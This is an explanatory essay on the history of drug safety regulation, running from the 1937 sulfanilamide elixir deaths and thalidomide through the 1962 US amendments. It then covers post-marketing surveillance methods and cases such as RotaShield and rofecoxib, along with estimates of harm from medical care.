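Doctors had used sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, safely and effectively for some time as a tablet or powder. In 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers in the southern states wanted a liquid version. The company's chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze (Ballentine, 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). Massengill checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell, and sent 633 shipments around the country.

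Diethylene glycol destroys the kidneys. Akst's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* counts 105 victims, many of them children. Patients had drunk less than six of the 240 gallons that Massengill made. FDA inspectors and local health officials recovered the rest, some of it from a grave where the family had left the dead man's medicine.

Massengill had broken no law by selling an untested drug. The FDA could seize the elixir only because an "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol and this one had none. If the company had called it a solution, the agency would have had no power to recover it. A few simple animal tests or a search of the medical journals would have revealed the danger.

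The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required companies to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it, but the law had large gaps. A company did not have to show that the drug worked. If the FDA raised no objection within 60 days, the company could start selling, even if the agency had forgotten about the application. Companies could also give unapproved drugs to large numbers of doctors to try on patients, without telling the FDA how many doctors had them or making sure the patients knew.

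### A sedative that seemed harmless

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal launched thalidomide in late 1957 as a sedative called Contergan. Doctors soon found that it also relieved morning sickness. *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* (Vargesson, 2015) reports that companies sold the drug in 46 countries and advertised it as completely safe.

Grünenthal's evidence of safety came largely from mice. *The History of Thalidomide* reports that doses of more than 5,000 mg per kg did not kill them, while 300 mg per kg of phenobarbitone, an older sedative, killed half. But thalidomide barely dissolves in water, and the researchers never measured how much reached the animals' blood. George Somers, a pharmacologist at Distillers, the company that sold the drug in Britain, later gave mice a finely ground version in sugar solution and found it highly toxic.

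Nobody gave thalidomide to pregnant animals before it went on sale. Such tests were possible at the time, since researchers studying meprobamate, another sedative, had mated rats on the drug and examined their young.

Nerve damage was the first harm to attract attention. By October 1959 a German neurologist, Dr Voss, had seen three patients with damaged nerves after a year on Contergan, and he asked Grünenthal whether the drug could be responsible. Pharmacists and doctors had been sending the company similar complaints since April, but it replied that it had heard of no such side effects. On 31 December 1960 the *British Medical Journal* published a letter from a Scottish doctor, Leslie Florence, about four more patients. Their symptoms eased but did not disappear when they stopped the drug. By the end of May 1961 there were at least 1,300 cases.

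### Frances Kelsey asks for evidence

The American company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide in the US in September 1960. A sleeping pill seemed an easy assignment, so the FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency the month before. UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe* quotes her first reaction: "this couldn't be the perfect drug with no risk".

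In an oral history for the FDA, Kelsey recalled that many of the doctors' reports were closer to testimonials than to scientific studies. The chemist and the pharmacologist who reviewed the application with her also found problems. Before the 60 days ran out, Kelsey told Merrell that the application was incomplete, and the next version had deficiencies too.

Early in 1961 Kelsey read Florence's letter. She reasoned that if thalidomide could damage an adult's nerves within months, it might also harm a fetus exposed to it for much of a pregnancy. Merrell had studied the drug only in late pregnancy. The company offered to warn on the label that nobody knew whether the drug was safe for pregnant women, but was unwilling to run a study. It wanted approval quickly because sedatives sold best at Christmas.

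Kelsey said later that her objections to thalidomide were largely theoretical and rested on the lack of evidence that it was safe. She did not foresee the limb defects. Under the 1938 law, the lack of evidence was enough for her to withhold approval. If she had needed to prove that the drug was dangerous to a fetus, she would have had no evidence to offer.

She was also lucky that other countries were already selling the drug. Her objections delayed it for 14 months, and in that time doctors in Germany and Australia discovered that it caused birth defects. Without their findings, Merrell might eventually have produced better studies in adults, and thalidomide could then have gone on sale with a warning about pregnancy.

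The delay did not protect everyone in the US. Merrell had already given thalidomide to more than 1,000 doctors, telling some that approval was close and that they did not need to keep detailed records. Until April 1962, the FDA knew of only thirty or forty of these doctors. It eventually learned of 17 affected children born in the US. The mothers of about half of them had obtained the drug abroad.

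### Lenz and McBride

The first affected child was born in December 1956, before Contergan went on sale. The child's father worked for Grünenthal and had brought home samples for his wife. Over the next few years German doctors began to see babies with phocomelia, in which the long bones of the arms or legs are missing or very short, so a hand may grow almost directly from the shoulder. A gynaecologist in Munich who saw a case in 1959 could find no similar one in the German literature.

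Helmut Weicker, a paediatrician, came close to identifying the cause in August 1961. He had collected 20 cases, and five of the mothers mentioned Contergan. But he thought Americans were using the drug widely, and they were not reporting the defects, so he ruled it out. Kelsey recalled that Weicker had written to American hospitals and heard of cases in only one city, Cincinnati, where Merrell had its headquarters.

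The obstetrician William McBride delivered three babies with limb defects in Sydney between 4 May and 8 June 1961. He searched the mothers' notes and found that thalidomide was the only drug they had all taken. He persuaded his hospital to stop using it on 13 June and told the local representatives of Distillers. The company's London office did not receive his report until 21 November.

By then Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, had reached the same conclusion. He had questioned the mothers a second time, because many had not thought a sleeping pill worth mentioning or had unknowingly taken thalidomide in a medicine sold under another name. Sydney University Press reports that 41 of 46 mothers had taken it early in pregnancy. Lenz wrote to Grünenthal on 16 November, and within about three weeks the drug was off the market in West Germany and Britain. It stayed on sale in Canada until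 March 1962, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Thalidomide in Canada*.

Some experts still doubted that thalidomide caused the birth defects. In April 1962 Josef Warkany, a leading authority on birth defects, pointed out that some women had taken the drug and had healthy babies. Timing explains these births. Vargesson puts the dangerous period at roughly 20 to 36 days after fertilisation, so a woman who took thalidomide only later could have an unharmed child. The strongest evidence against the drug was the pattern of births. O&G Magazine's *Making headlines* notes that the defects appeared in each country seven to eight months after sales began, and they became rare again after the drug was withdrawn.

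Nobody knows how many children thalidomide harmed. Vargesson gives over 10,000, and *Shoulder joint replacement can improve quality of life and outcome* gives 10,000 to 12,000. The Conversation's *We need answers to the thalidomide tragedy to ensure drug safety today* gives 24,000. None of these totals can include all the miscarriages. As many as 40% of the severely affected babies died in infancy.

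### Why anyone noticed

McBride's hospital delivered about 4,000 babies a year, or roughly 385 in the five weeks that covered his three cases. According to *Middle-aged individuals with thalidomide embryopathy have undergone few surgical limb procedures*, four to six babies in 10,000 normally have a limb defect of any kind. Even at the higher rate, the chance of three or more cases among 385 births is below 2 in 1,000. The chance of three cases of phocomelia was far smaller, because it is much rarer than limb defects in general. McBride chose those weeks because of the cases, so the calculation overstates how unlikely they were, but he was right to be alarmed.

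Suppose thalidomide had instead caused three extra cases of various common abnormalities. McBride estimated that about 1.5% of babies had some abnormality, which would be about six in those five weeks. The extra cases would have raised that to nine, but nine or more would occur by chance about 13% of the time, so probably nobody would have searched the mothers' notes.

Lenz and Knapp (1962), in *Die Thalidomid-Embryopathie*, found that the new defect affected 0.17% of babies born in Hamburg. The background rate of abnormal births was 1.5%, so this would have raised the total by only about a ninth. Doctors found the cause because nearly all the extra cases were of a kind they had never seen before.

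The harm from diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen, took much longer to detect. American doctors prescribed it from the 1940s to prevent miscarriage. The babies usually looked healthy, but about one in 1,000 exposed daughters later developed a rare cancer of the vagina or cervix, typically in her teens or twenties. The James Lind Library's *Thalidomide an unanticipated adverse effect* recounts that one patient's mother suggested the link to DES. In 1971 the Boston doctors Herbst, Ulfelder and Poskanzer compared eight young women with vaginal cancer to 32 without it. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES while pregnant, and none of the other 32 women's mothers had.

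DES therefore remained in use for about three decades, and several million American mothers and children were exposed. The harm came to light only because this cancer was almost unheard of in patients so young, as phocomelia had been in newborns. No trial before sale would have run long enough to find it. But a trial could have shown that DES did not prevent miscarriage, as researchers in Chicago reported from a controlled trial in 1953. Doctors went on prescribing it anyway. Requiring proof of benefit can prevent harm that nobody has yet discovered.

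### The 1962 amendments

Senator Estes Kefauver had been trying for years to tighten the drug laws. After the *Washington Post* reported on Kelsey and thalidomide in July 1962, the opposition collapsed, and Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments unanimously that autumn. The FDA added detailed rules for trials in 1963.

| | From 1938 | After the 1962 amendments and 1963 rules |
|---|---|---|
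| Evidence needed before sale | Safety | Safety, and effectiveness shown in well-controlled studies |
| If the FDA does nothing | The company may sell the drug after 60 days | The company must wait for the FDA's approval |
| Before the first human trial | No need to consult the FDA | The company sends the FDA its animal results, trial plan and investigators' qualifications |
| During trials | The company decides what to report, and when | The company reports alarming side effects at once and sends an update every year |
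| Patients in trials | No federal duty to tell them the drug is experimental | Doctors must obtain consent, with limited exceptions |

Senator Jacob Javits proposed the consent rule late in the debate. The FDA visited the doctors who had received thalidomide from Merrell and found that many had never told patients the drug was experimental.

Thalidomide was a strange reason to require proof of effectiveness, the best-known of these changes, because it was an effective sedative. The rules on trials dealt more directly with what had gone wrong in the US. Under those rules, the FDA would have known who had the drug, and Merrell might not have been able to use a supposed trial to advertise it.

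Neither West Germany nor Britain legally required new drugs to be approved before sale when Grünenthal launched Contergan. Britain set up a Committee on Safety of Drugs in 1963, and companies agreed not to sell a new drug without its clearance. The Medicines Act of 1968 replaced this voluntary arrangement with compulsory licences. The European Economic Community told its members in 1965 to require authorisation before sale, but West Germany did not fully require proof of safety and effectiveness until 1978, when a law passed in 1976 took effect. Several countries also set up schemes for doctors to report suspected harm from drugs.

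Regulators also began to expect tests on pregnant animals. These might have caught thalidomide if researchers had chosen the right species. Somers gave the drug to pregnant rabbits after its withdrawal, and by April 1962 he had reported offspring with shortened front legs. In rats, the drug more often killed the embryos, which the mother's body then absorbed. Mice are less sensitive still, so a company that tested only mice could have missed the danger.

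### Back on sale

In 1964 Jacob Sheskin, a doctor in Jerusalem, gave thalidomide to a leprosy patient who could not sleep because of a painful complication of the disease. The patient's sores began to heal. Doctors kept using the drug for this complication, and the FDA approved it in 1998. Researchers later found that it also works against multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow.

The FDA approved thalidomide under the S.T.E.P.S. programme (System for Thalidomide Education and Prescribing Safety). Only registered doctors and pharmacists could supply it, and no more than four weeks' worth at a time. Women who could become pregnant had to take regular pregnancy tests and use two forms of contraception. Men had to use condoms, because the drug passes into semen.

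At the time, nobody could explain how thalidomide damages an embryo. In 2010 Ito and colleagues in Japan found that it binds to cereblon, a protein that helps determine which proteins a cell destroys. When they gave zebrafish and chick embryos a form of cereblon that thalidomide binds only weakly, the embryos were largely protected from the drug. In 2018 two teams showed that the drug makes human cereblon target SALL4 for destruction. Embryos need this protein to form limbs, and people who inherit a faulty SALL4 gene can have similar defects. The drug does not have this effect on SALL4 in mice, which helps explain why it does not easily harm them.

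These discoveries came 12 and 20 years after the FDA's approval. The precautions did not depend on them, because doctors needed to know only that thalidomide harms embryos and that a patient was not pregnant.

Restrictions on thalidomide fail when people don't follow them. Vargesson describes a new generation of affected children in Brazil, where leprosy is more common and the safeguards around the drug were weaker than in the US. Some patients there shared their tablets with others, and some did not understand the danger or had never heard of it.

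### What approval costs

A regulator can also harm patients by keeping out a good drug. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, tried to measure this harm for the 1962 amendments. He compared the money patients saved by not buying useless drugs with the benefits they lost because useful ones never reached them. He estimated that the lost benefits were much greater than the savings, and that the net effect was like a 5–10% tax on drug purchases.

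Peltzman's argument depends on how many drugs companies would have launched without the amendments. According to *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), an article critical of the FDA, his model closely matched the drug market before 1962, when companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year, and predicted 41 a year afterwards. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours less regulation, puts the actual number at 17 a year in the late 1960s. It adds that by 1976 a new drug cost an estimated $24 million to develop, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s.

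Other critics pointed to a "drug lag", in which Americans waited years for medicines that Europeans already had. William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist who popularised the idea, estimated that practolol, a heart drug sold in Britain, could save 10,000 American lives a year.

The FDA may be too cautious because approving a dangerous drug is a more visible mistake than delaying a good one. Journalists can find the victims of a dangerous drug, but patients who die because a good drug was delayed seem to have died of their disease. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal for holding up thalidomide, and a reviewer is unlikely to get one for approving a useful drug a year sooner.

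Suppose one in 100 new drugs would kill 5,000 people before doctors noticed, and an extra year of testing would catch it. If five of the other drugs would each save 500 lives a year, the delay would prevent 5,000 deaths and cause 2,500, so it would be worthwhile. If those five would each save 2,000 lives a year, the delay would cause 10,000 deaths, twice as many as it prevented. Neither side in the dispute had reliable figures for both the deaths that testing would prevent and the deaths that delay would cause.

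Peltzman's estimate is open to several objections. The number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962. It fell in other countries too, which suggests that companies were running out of easy discoveries. In 1978 the economists Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas found that drug research had become less productive in Britain as well, though the decline was steeper in the US. They concluded that regulation explained part of the fall. A count of new drugs also gives a minor variant of an existing pill the same weight as a breakthrough.

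A deeper problem is valuing the drugs that patients lost. Peltzman inferred their value largely from demand, which is reliable only if doctors and patients can soon tell which drugs work. The 1962 law also made the FDA review drugs it had cleared since 1938. By 1984 it had found about 1,050 of some 3,400 products ineffective, though doctors had been prescribing many of those 1,050 for decades.

Practolol turned out to be a poor example of the drug lag because it damaged some patients' eyes and caused scarring inside the abdomen. Its manufacturer withdrew it from general use in Britain in 1975. But Wardell was right about the wider class of drugs, because later trials showed that other beta blockers save lives after a heart attack.

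The lag has largely disappeared. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and in recent years most of the new drugs it approved have reached Americans before patients elsewhere. But faster reviews don't shorten the trials, which take most of the time and money needed to develop a drug, so they do little to address Peltzman's complaint about drugs that companies never develop.

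## Watching for harm after a drug is on sale

Doctors who suspected that thalidomide was causing harm had no official body to report to, so they wrote to the manufacturer or to a medical journal. Britain set up a national reporting scheme, the Yellow Card, in 1964, and most countries now have something similar. These schemes are the oldest part of pharmacovigilance, the detection and assessment of drug harms, chiefly after a drug is on sale. Much of it involves looking for harms that trials were too small or too short to reveal.

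### From a report to a warning

Suppose a patient's face swells a week after she starts a new tablet. The swelling is an adverse event, meaning any harm that follows treatment. It counts as an adverse drug reaction only if someone judges that the drug caused it. Her doctor may have no way of knowing, but can report it anyway. The European Medicines Agency, in *Reporting suspected side effects* (2026), asks patients to report suspected side effects too, even if the cause is unclear or the leaflet already lists the effect.

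In the US, doctors and patients report drug reactions voluntarily, but companies must pass on what they hear, within 15 days if the reaction is serious and not on the label. The FDA has been processing about 6 million reports a year on everything it regulates, from drugs to pet food. Coders give each description a standard term, so "puffy lips" and "swollen face" can be counted together. They also look for duplicates, because the patient, the doctor and the company may all report the same case.

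Reviewers then look for a signal, which is information that suggests a new link between a drug and a harm and is strong enough to justify an investigation. One good report can be enough. If the swelling went down when the patient stopped the tablets and came back when she restarted them, the tablets are the likely cause. But reviewers usually need a pattern across many reports.

A 2007 law directs the FDA to screen its database every two weeks and publish potential signals every quarter. The FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* stresses that a drug on the list is only under evaluation. If the evaluation confirms the risk, the FDA can require a new warning on the label or restrict who may prescribe the drug, as it did with thalidomide. In the worst cases the drug comes off the market, usually because the company agrees to withdraw it.

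### The proportional reporting ratio

Nobody can read millions of reports side by side, so reviewers use a computer to find drugs with an unusually large share of reports about one harm. The simplest measure is the proportional reporting ratio. Suppose a drug has 1,000 reports and 30 of them mention liver failure. All other drugs together have 100,000 reports, of which 500 mention it. Then

ratio = (30 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (500 ÷ 100,000) = 0.03 ÷ 0.005 = 6

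If liver failure were as common among this drug's reports as among the others, only five would have mentioned it. One widely used rule flags a drug when at least three reports mention the harm, that number is at least twice the expected number, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference. This drug would easily meet all three conditions.

The database doesn't show how many people took the drug, so a ratio of 6 doesn't mean the drug makes liver failure six times as likely. If 10,000 people took it, 30 cases would be 1 in 333, but if 10 million did, they would be 1 in 333,000, which might be no more than the usual rate.

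The ratio also depends on what else people report. If the drug also causes nausea and 5,000 more patients report that, liver failure accounts for 30 of 6,000 reports, so the ratio falls to 1 and the signal disappears, though the drug is injuring as many livers as before. If a newspaper story instead prompts doctors to report 60 more cases of liver failure, the count becomes 90 of 1,060 and the ratio rises to 17. A drug for hepatitis will attract reports of liver failure even if it is harmless.

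### Counting the people who took it

To calculate a risk, researchers need to know how many people took the drug and for how long. Insurers and hospitals have much of this information because they record prescriptions and diagnoses. The 2007 law also required the FDA to build a system for using these records, which became Sentinel. Participating insurers and hospitals keep their own patients' records but arrange them in the same format. When the FDA has a question, it sends them all the same computer program, and they run it and return the totals.

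The blood thinner dabigatran, approved in the US in 2010 as an alternative to warfarin, shows why this helps. The FDA soon received many more reports of serious bleeding for dabigatran than for warfarin. But doctors had known for half a century that warfarin causes bleeding, and they rarely reported it. When the FDA compared new users of the two drugs in a pilot version of Sentinel, bleeding was no more common on dabigatran. A later FDA study of older patients found more bleeding in the gut on dabigatran than on warfarin, but less in the brain.

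When patients aren't randomly assigned to drugs, those on one drug may be sicker than those on the other, and insurers often don't know who smokes or buys aspirin without a prescription. One way to avoid this problem is to compare each patient with themselves at another time.

Suppose 60 people each had one seizure during a year in which they took a drug for four weeks. Twelve had it during those four weeks, or three a week, and 48 had it during the other 48 weeks, or one a week. The rate was three times as high on the drug. The patients' genes and long-standing habits can't explain this, because they were the same all year. An infection could, if it both led the doctor to prescribe the drug and caused the seizure. This comparison also works badly for harms that kill the patient or make doctors stop prescribing the drug.

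### How much goes unreported

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviews 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers searched intensively for drug reactions and then checked how many had been reported to a reporting scheme. In the median study, 94% of the reactions had not been reported. The middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

Underreporting matters more because doctors leave out serious reactions as well as mild or familiar ones. In general practice they reported serious reactions more often, but about 80% still went unreported. In the hospital studies that looked at serious reactions separately, 95% went unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a reaction in which large areas of skin peel away. Of 674 episodes over six years, only 4% were reported to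 the national scheme.

Multiplying the reports by a standard factor won't give a reliable total. If 94% of cases go unreported, each report represents about 17 cases, but at 82% it represents between five and six, and at 98% it represents 50. The proportional reporting ratio is less affected by under-reporting. If doctors reported exactly one in ten of every kind of harm from every drug, the ratio would still be 6, but in practice reporting is uneven.

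*Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updated an earlier review that had closely linked underreporting to what health professionals know and think about reporting. Some underreporting probably happens simply because a busy doctor has little to gain from filling in a form about a reaction the drug may not have caused.

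### RotaShield, 1999

Reporting can still work quickly. The US licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in young children, on 31 August 1998. In earlier trials, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 of 4,633 others developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another and blocks it. The difference could easily have been due to chance, but the manufacturer, Wyeth, listed the condition on the label, and officials asked doctors to report any cases.

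By 7 July 1999, the national vaccine database, VAERS, had 15 reports of intussusception after rotavirus vaccination. *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, from the US public health agency CDC, compares that number with the number expected by chance. Before the vaccine, 51 in every 100,000 infants in New York went to hospital with intussusception each year, or about one in 100,000 each week. Infants had received about 1.5 million doses, so about 15 would have had an intussusception in the week after a dose even if the vaccine were harmless.

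The 15 reports were cause for concern even though 15 cases were expected, because doctors report only some of the cases they see. VAERS had received only four reports of intussusception after all other vaccines in the previous eight years. Twelve of the 15 infants had also fallen ill within a week of a dose, but this was weaker evidence than it looks, because parents and doctors are more likely to suspect a vaccine when the illness follows soon after it.

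The CDC then turned to places where it could count the doses. At Kaiser Permanente, a health insurer and hospital group, 9,802 infants in northern California had received the vaccine. In the week after a dose, intussusception was 5.7 times as common as in unvaccinated infants of similar age. That estimate was based on a single case, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 50. The rate also appeared higher in early figures from Minnesota. On 16 July the CDC recommended postponing vaccination, though it acknowledged that nothing had been proved. The rotavirus season was still months away in most of the country, so waiting would do little harm.

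Larger studies soon confirmed the danger. *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception* describes one that compared 429 affected infants with 1,763 others. The risk was 37 times normal three to seven days after the first dose, and a separate study of 463,277 children found it was 30 times normal. The vaccine caused one extra case for every 5,000 to 11,000 infants who received it. Wyeth recalled it in October 1999. About half of the cases had gone unreported, a far smaller share than Hazell and Shakir's median, probably because doctors had learned what to look for from the label and then from the news.

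The withdrawal made more sense in the US than elsewhere. Rotavirus killed 20 to 40 American children a year but about 600,000 worldwide, and for a child in a poor country the vaccine's benefits would probably have far outweighed a 1 in 10,000 risk of a blocked bowel. Replacement vaccines arrived in 2006, each after trials with more than 60,000 infants.

### Rofecoxib, 1999–2004

Merck launched rofecoxib (Vioxx) in 1999 as an arthritis painkiller that was gentler on the stomach. The first strong evidence against it came in 2000 from VIGOR, a trial of about 8,000 patients. Patients on rofecoxib had about five times as many heart attacks as those on naproxen, an older painkiller. VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show whether rofecoxib was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. Merck favoured the second explanation. Rofecoxib stayed on sale, and its label did not include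 the finding until 2002.

Merck settled the matter by accident in a trial called APPROVe, which tested whether rofecoxib could prevent growths in the bowel. It gave 2,586 patients either the drug or a placebo. Heart attacks, strokes and other events caused by clots affected 46 patients on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004.

Insurance records also linked rofecoxib to heart disease. Graham, Campen and colleagues (2005), in *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death*, studied 1.4 million Kaiser patients in California who had taken rofecoxib or a related painkiller. They identified 8,143 heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths, matched each patient with four similar people, and compared the drugs the two groups had been taking. The odds of serious heart disease on high doses of rofecoxib were 3.58 times those on celecoxib, a rival drug.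 On standard doses they were 1.47 times as high, a difference just short of statistical significance. Naproxen gave no protection. The records ended in December 2001, nearly three years before rofecoxib was withdrawn, so Kaiser already had some of the evidence while doctors were still prescribing the drug.

David Graham, who led the study and worked in drug safety at the FDA, told the US Senate that its results implied nearly 28,000 extra heart attacks and sudden deaths, an estimate he called extremely conservative (*Testimony of David J. Graham*, 2004). Using the risks from VIGOR and APPROVe gave a much higher range. *Rofecoxib caused excess heart disease* (Mayor, 2005) reports the published version as 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the US. KFF Health News' *FDA Allows Research on Painkiller Vioxx by Graham To Be Published* gives his estimate of deaths as up to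 55,000. Steven Galson, then acting head of the FDA's drug centre, called the figures irresponsible and "junk science".

The estimates differ so much because of how researchers calculate them:

extra cases = years of use by all patients × usual yearly rate × (relative risk − 1)

Raising the relative risk from 1.5 to 2 doubles the estimated number of extra cases, and the studies were too small to distinguish between those values. The figure of 55,000 deaths is also based on the top of the range and on the assumption that 40% of the patients died. In the Kaiser study, 27% of all cases were fatal. At that rate, 28,000 extra cases would mean about 7,600 deaths. Galson was right that the total is very uncertain, but APPROVe, which had a placebo group, leaves little doubt that the drug caused harm.

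### Why the commoner harm took longer to find

| | RotaShield | Rofecoxib |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Intussusception | Heart attacks, strokes and other clots |
| Usual rate | About 1 in 100,000 infants a week | About 1 in 130 patients a year, on placebo in APPROVe |
| Extra harm | 1 in 5,000 to 11,000 vaccinated infants | About 1 in 140 patients a year, in APPROVe |
| Timing | Mostly within a week or so of a dose | Spread over months or years of use |
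| Time on the market | Under 11 months before the CDC's advice to postpone | More than five years |

A year on rofecoxib was roughly 70 times as likely to cause the harm listed for it in the table as a course of RotaShield was to cause its own. The harm from rofecoxib was still harder to notice, because the drug only doubled the rate of something that happens to many older people anyway. A doctor with 50 patients on the drug for a year would have expected 0.4 of these events without it and 0.8 with it. No doctor could notice that difference, and few would blame a painkiller when a 65-year-old had a heart attack.

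The vaccine's harm was easier to notice because intussusception is rare and the vaccine multiplied its usual rate many times over within a few days. Thalidomide's harm had been easier to notice for much the same reason, since phocomelia is also rare. But even a harm with a low background rate is hard to notice if the drug causes it extremely rarely. The oral polio vaccine paralysed about one person per 750,000 to 1.2 million doses, so a country might have to give millions of doses before anyone saw a pattern.

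### How long it takes to act

A 2017 study by Downing and colleagues followed the 222 new drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. By early 2017, 71 of them (32%) had been the subject of a serious safety action. The 123 actions included 61 new or stronger boxed warnings, 59 safety announcements and three withdrawals. The median time from approval to a first action was 4.2 years, according to Fricker's report on the study for the news site ecancer.

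*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports that of 52 cancer drugs the FDA approved early on limited evidence, 36 (69%) had a later safety action, after a median of 2.2 years. This share is much higher than the earlier one but not directly comparable, because most of the actions were ordinary additions to the label's warnings, which Downing and colleagues didn't count. Six of the 52 drugs received a new boxed warning and two left the market for safety reasons.

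Withdrawing a harmful drug often takes years. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) covers drugs that at least one country withdrew, nearly all between 1953 and 2013. The median delay from the first published report of the harm to the first withdrawal was six years. For drugs launched after 1960, the median was three years, but a quarter of these drugs took eight years or more.

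Some of this delay is reasonable. Onakpoya and colleagues knew which early reports had turned out to be right, but regulators at the time had to pick them out from many that were wrong. The improvement is also smaller than it appears, because a drug launched in 2005 could be in the study only if a country had withdrawn it within about nine years, so the slowest cases among recent drugs are missing.

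Even so, drugs whose harms were reported sooner did not leave the market any faster after the first report. Case reports were the best evidence of harm for 71% of the withdrawn drugs, which suggests nobody had followed up the early suspicions with a proper study. Withdrawal in one country often had little effect elsewhere. Only 43 of the 462 drugs were withdrawn worldwide, and 179 were withdrawn in just one country.

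### Unfinished studies and new databases

The FDA can approve a drug on condition that the company keeps studying it. Wyeth, for example, had to pay for the Kaiser study of RotaShield. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* describes the FDA relying more on such studies as it approves more drugs on fewer and shorter trials. But Woloshin and colleagues reported in 2017 that, of 614 studies that the FDA required or companies agreed to in 2009 and 2010, about a fifth had not started five or six years later, and little more than half were complete. Patients keep taking the drug in the meantime, and a company has little commercial reason to hurry a study that might reduce its sales.

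In August 2025 the FDA began publishing adverse event reports on drugs daily instead of quarterly. On 11 March 2026 it launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), a single public database for reports on drugs, vaccines, cosmetics and animal products. Medical devices, food and tobacco were due to follow by the end of May. The seven older databases had cost about $37 million a year to run, and the agency expects to save about $120 million over five years.

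Anyone can now see a report much sooner, but AEMS still doesn't show how many people took each product. *The FDA's New Adverse Event Dashboard*, a commentary in The Scientist by drug safety researchers, adds that AEMS contains duplicates and doesn't calculate any measure like the proportional reporting ratio. The commentary warns that the public may misread the raw counts. During the COVID-19 pandemic, anti-vaccine groups treated every death in VAERS as caused by a vaccine. In a 2022 survey, only about one in four American adults understood that the reports are unverified and that a reported death may have nothing to do with the vaccine.

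In October 2026 the US health department announced a plan that includes an updated monitoring system for vaccines and payments to doctors who report suspected side effects (Alvarado, 2026, *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting*). Paying doctors for their time could reduce under-reporting. It would also bring in more reports of illnesses that happened after a vaccination by coincidence, so reports to VAERS would rise even if the vaccines were as safe as before.

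## How much harm medicine accepts

RotaShield and rofecoxib left the market, but doctors still prescribe many drugs they know will kill a small share of patients. Nobody has an exact count of the deaths. Published estimates of preventable deaths in American hospitals alone range from about 22,000 to about 400,000 a year. Other well-known estimates include unpreventable deaths, and people often quote them all as if they measured the same thing.

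### Reactions, errors and complications

Iatrogenic harm is any harm that medical care causes, including adverse drug reactions, errors and complications. An error occurs when staff choose the wrong plan or carry out a plan wrongly. Complications are new problems that follow a treatment, such as an infected wound, and can occur with or without an error.

| What happened | Adverse drug reaction? | Error? |
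|---|---|---|
| A clot-dissolving drug, rightly given for a heart attack, causes a fatal bleed in the brain | Yes | No |
| A nurse misreads a prescription and gives ten times the dose | Many studies exclude overdoses | Yes |
| A wound becomes infected after a faultless operation | No | No |
| A doctor mistakes a blood clot in the lung for a chest infection | No | Yes |

The bleed is an example from *Preventable deaths due to problems in care in English acute hospitals* (Hogan, Healey and colleagues, 2012). Good care can kill a patient, and a patient who dies after a serious error may have been too ill to survive anyway. Reviewers counting preventable deaths therefore have to judge whether the care contributed to each death and whether better care would have prevented it.

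Medicines cause a minority of the harm in hospitals. *The incidence and nature of in-hospital adverse events* (de Vries et al., 2008), a review of eight studies, found that a median of 9.2% of patients had an adverse event. Operations accounted for 39.6% of these events and medicines for 15.1%. *Preventable medication harm across health care settings*, a review of 81 studies, reports that medicines harmed 9% of patients, including 3% whose harm was preventable. By that estimate, about two-thirds of the harm from medicines was not preventable.

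### Patients whom drugs put in hospital

In 1998 Lazarou and colleagues pooled 39 studies of drug reactions in American hospitals. They left out overdoses and mistakes in giving the drug, so their total is not a count of medical errors. *Adverse Drug Reactions in Hospital In-Patients* reports their finding that 6.7% of patients had a serious reaction, either before admission or during their stay, and 0.32% died of one. At that death rate, drug reactions would have killed about 106,000 of the 33 million patients admitted in 1994, making them one of the country's leading causes of death.

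The studies dated from 1966 to 1996. *Increase of 10% in the Rate of Adverse Drug Reactions* notes that they also differed in their patients, how they looked for reactions, and what they counted as a reaction. An average of such different studies may not describe American hospitals in 1994 or any other year.

Two Liverpool studies give firmer figures for people whose reactions began before they reached hospital. Pirmohamed and colleagues published the first in 2004. *Adverse drug reactions, multimorbidity and polypharmacy* (Osanlou, Walker and colleagues, 2022) reviewed a month of medical admissions at one of the hospitals from the first study.

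| | Pirmohamed and colleagues | Osanlou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 18,820 | 1,187 |
| Caused or partly caused by a drug reaction | 6.5% | 16.5% |
| Deaths directly due to a reaction | 28 (0.15%) | 4 (0.34%) |

The patients in the later study were taking an average of eight medicines, and the risk of a reaction rose with each extra one. But some of the increase comes from how the researchers counted. The later study left out surgical patients, and more than a tenth of its reactions were pneumonias that doctors had only recently begun to attribute to steroid inhalers. The reviewers rated 43% of the reactions as only "possible". Four deaths are also too few to show that the death rate rose. If the rate had stayed at 0.15%, a month with 1,187 admissions would still have had four or more deaths about one time in ten.

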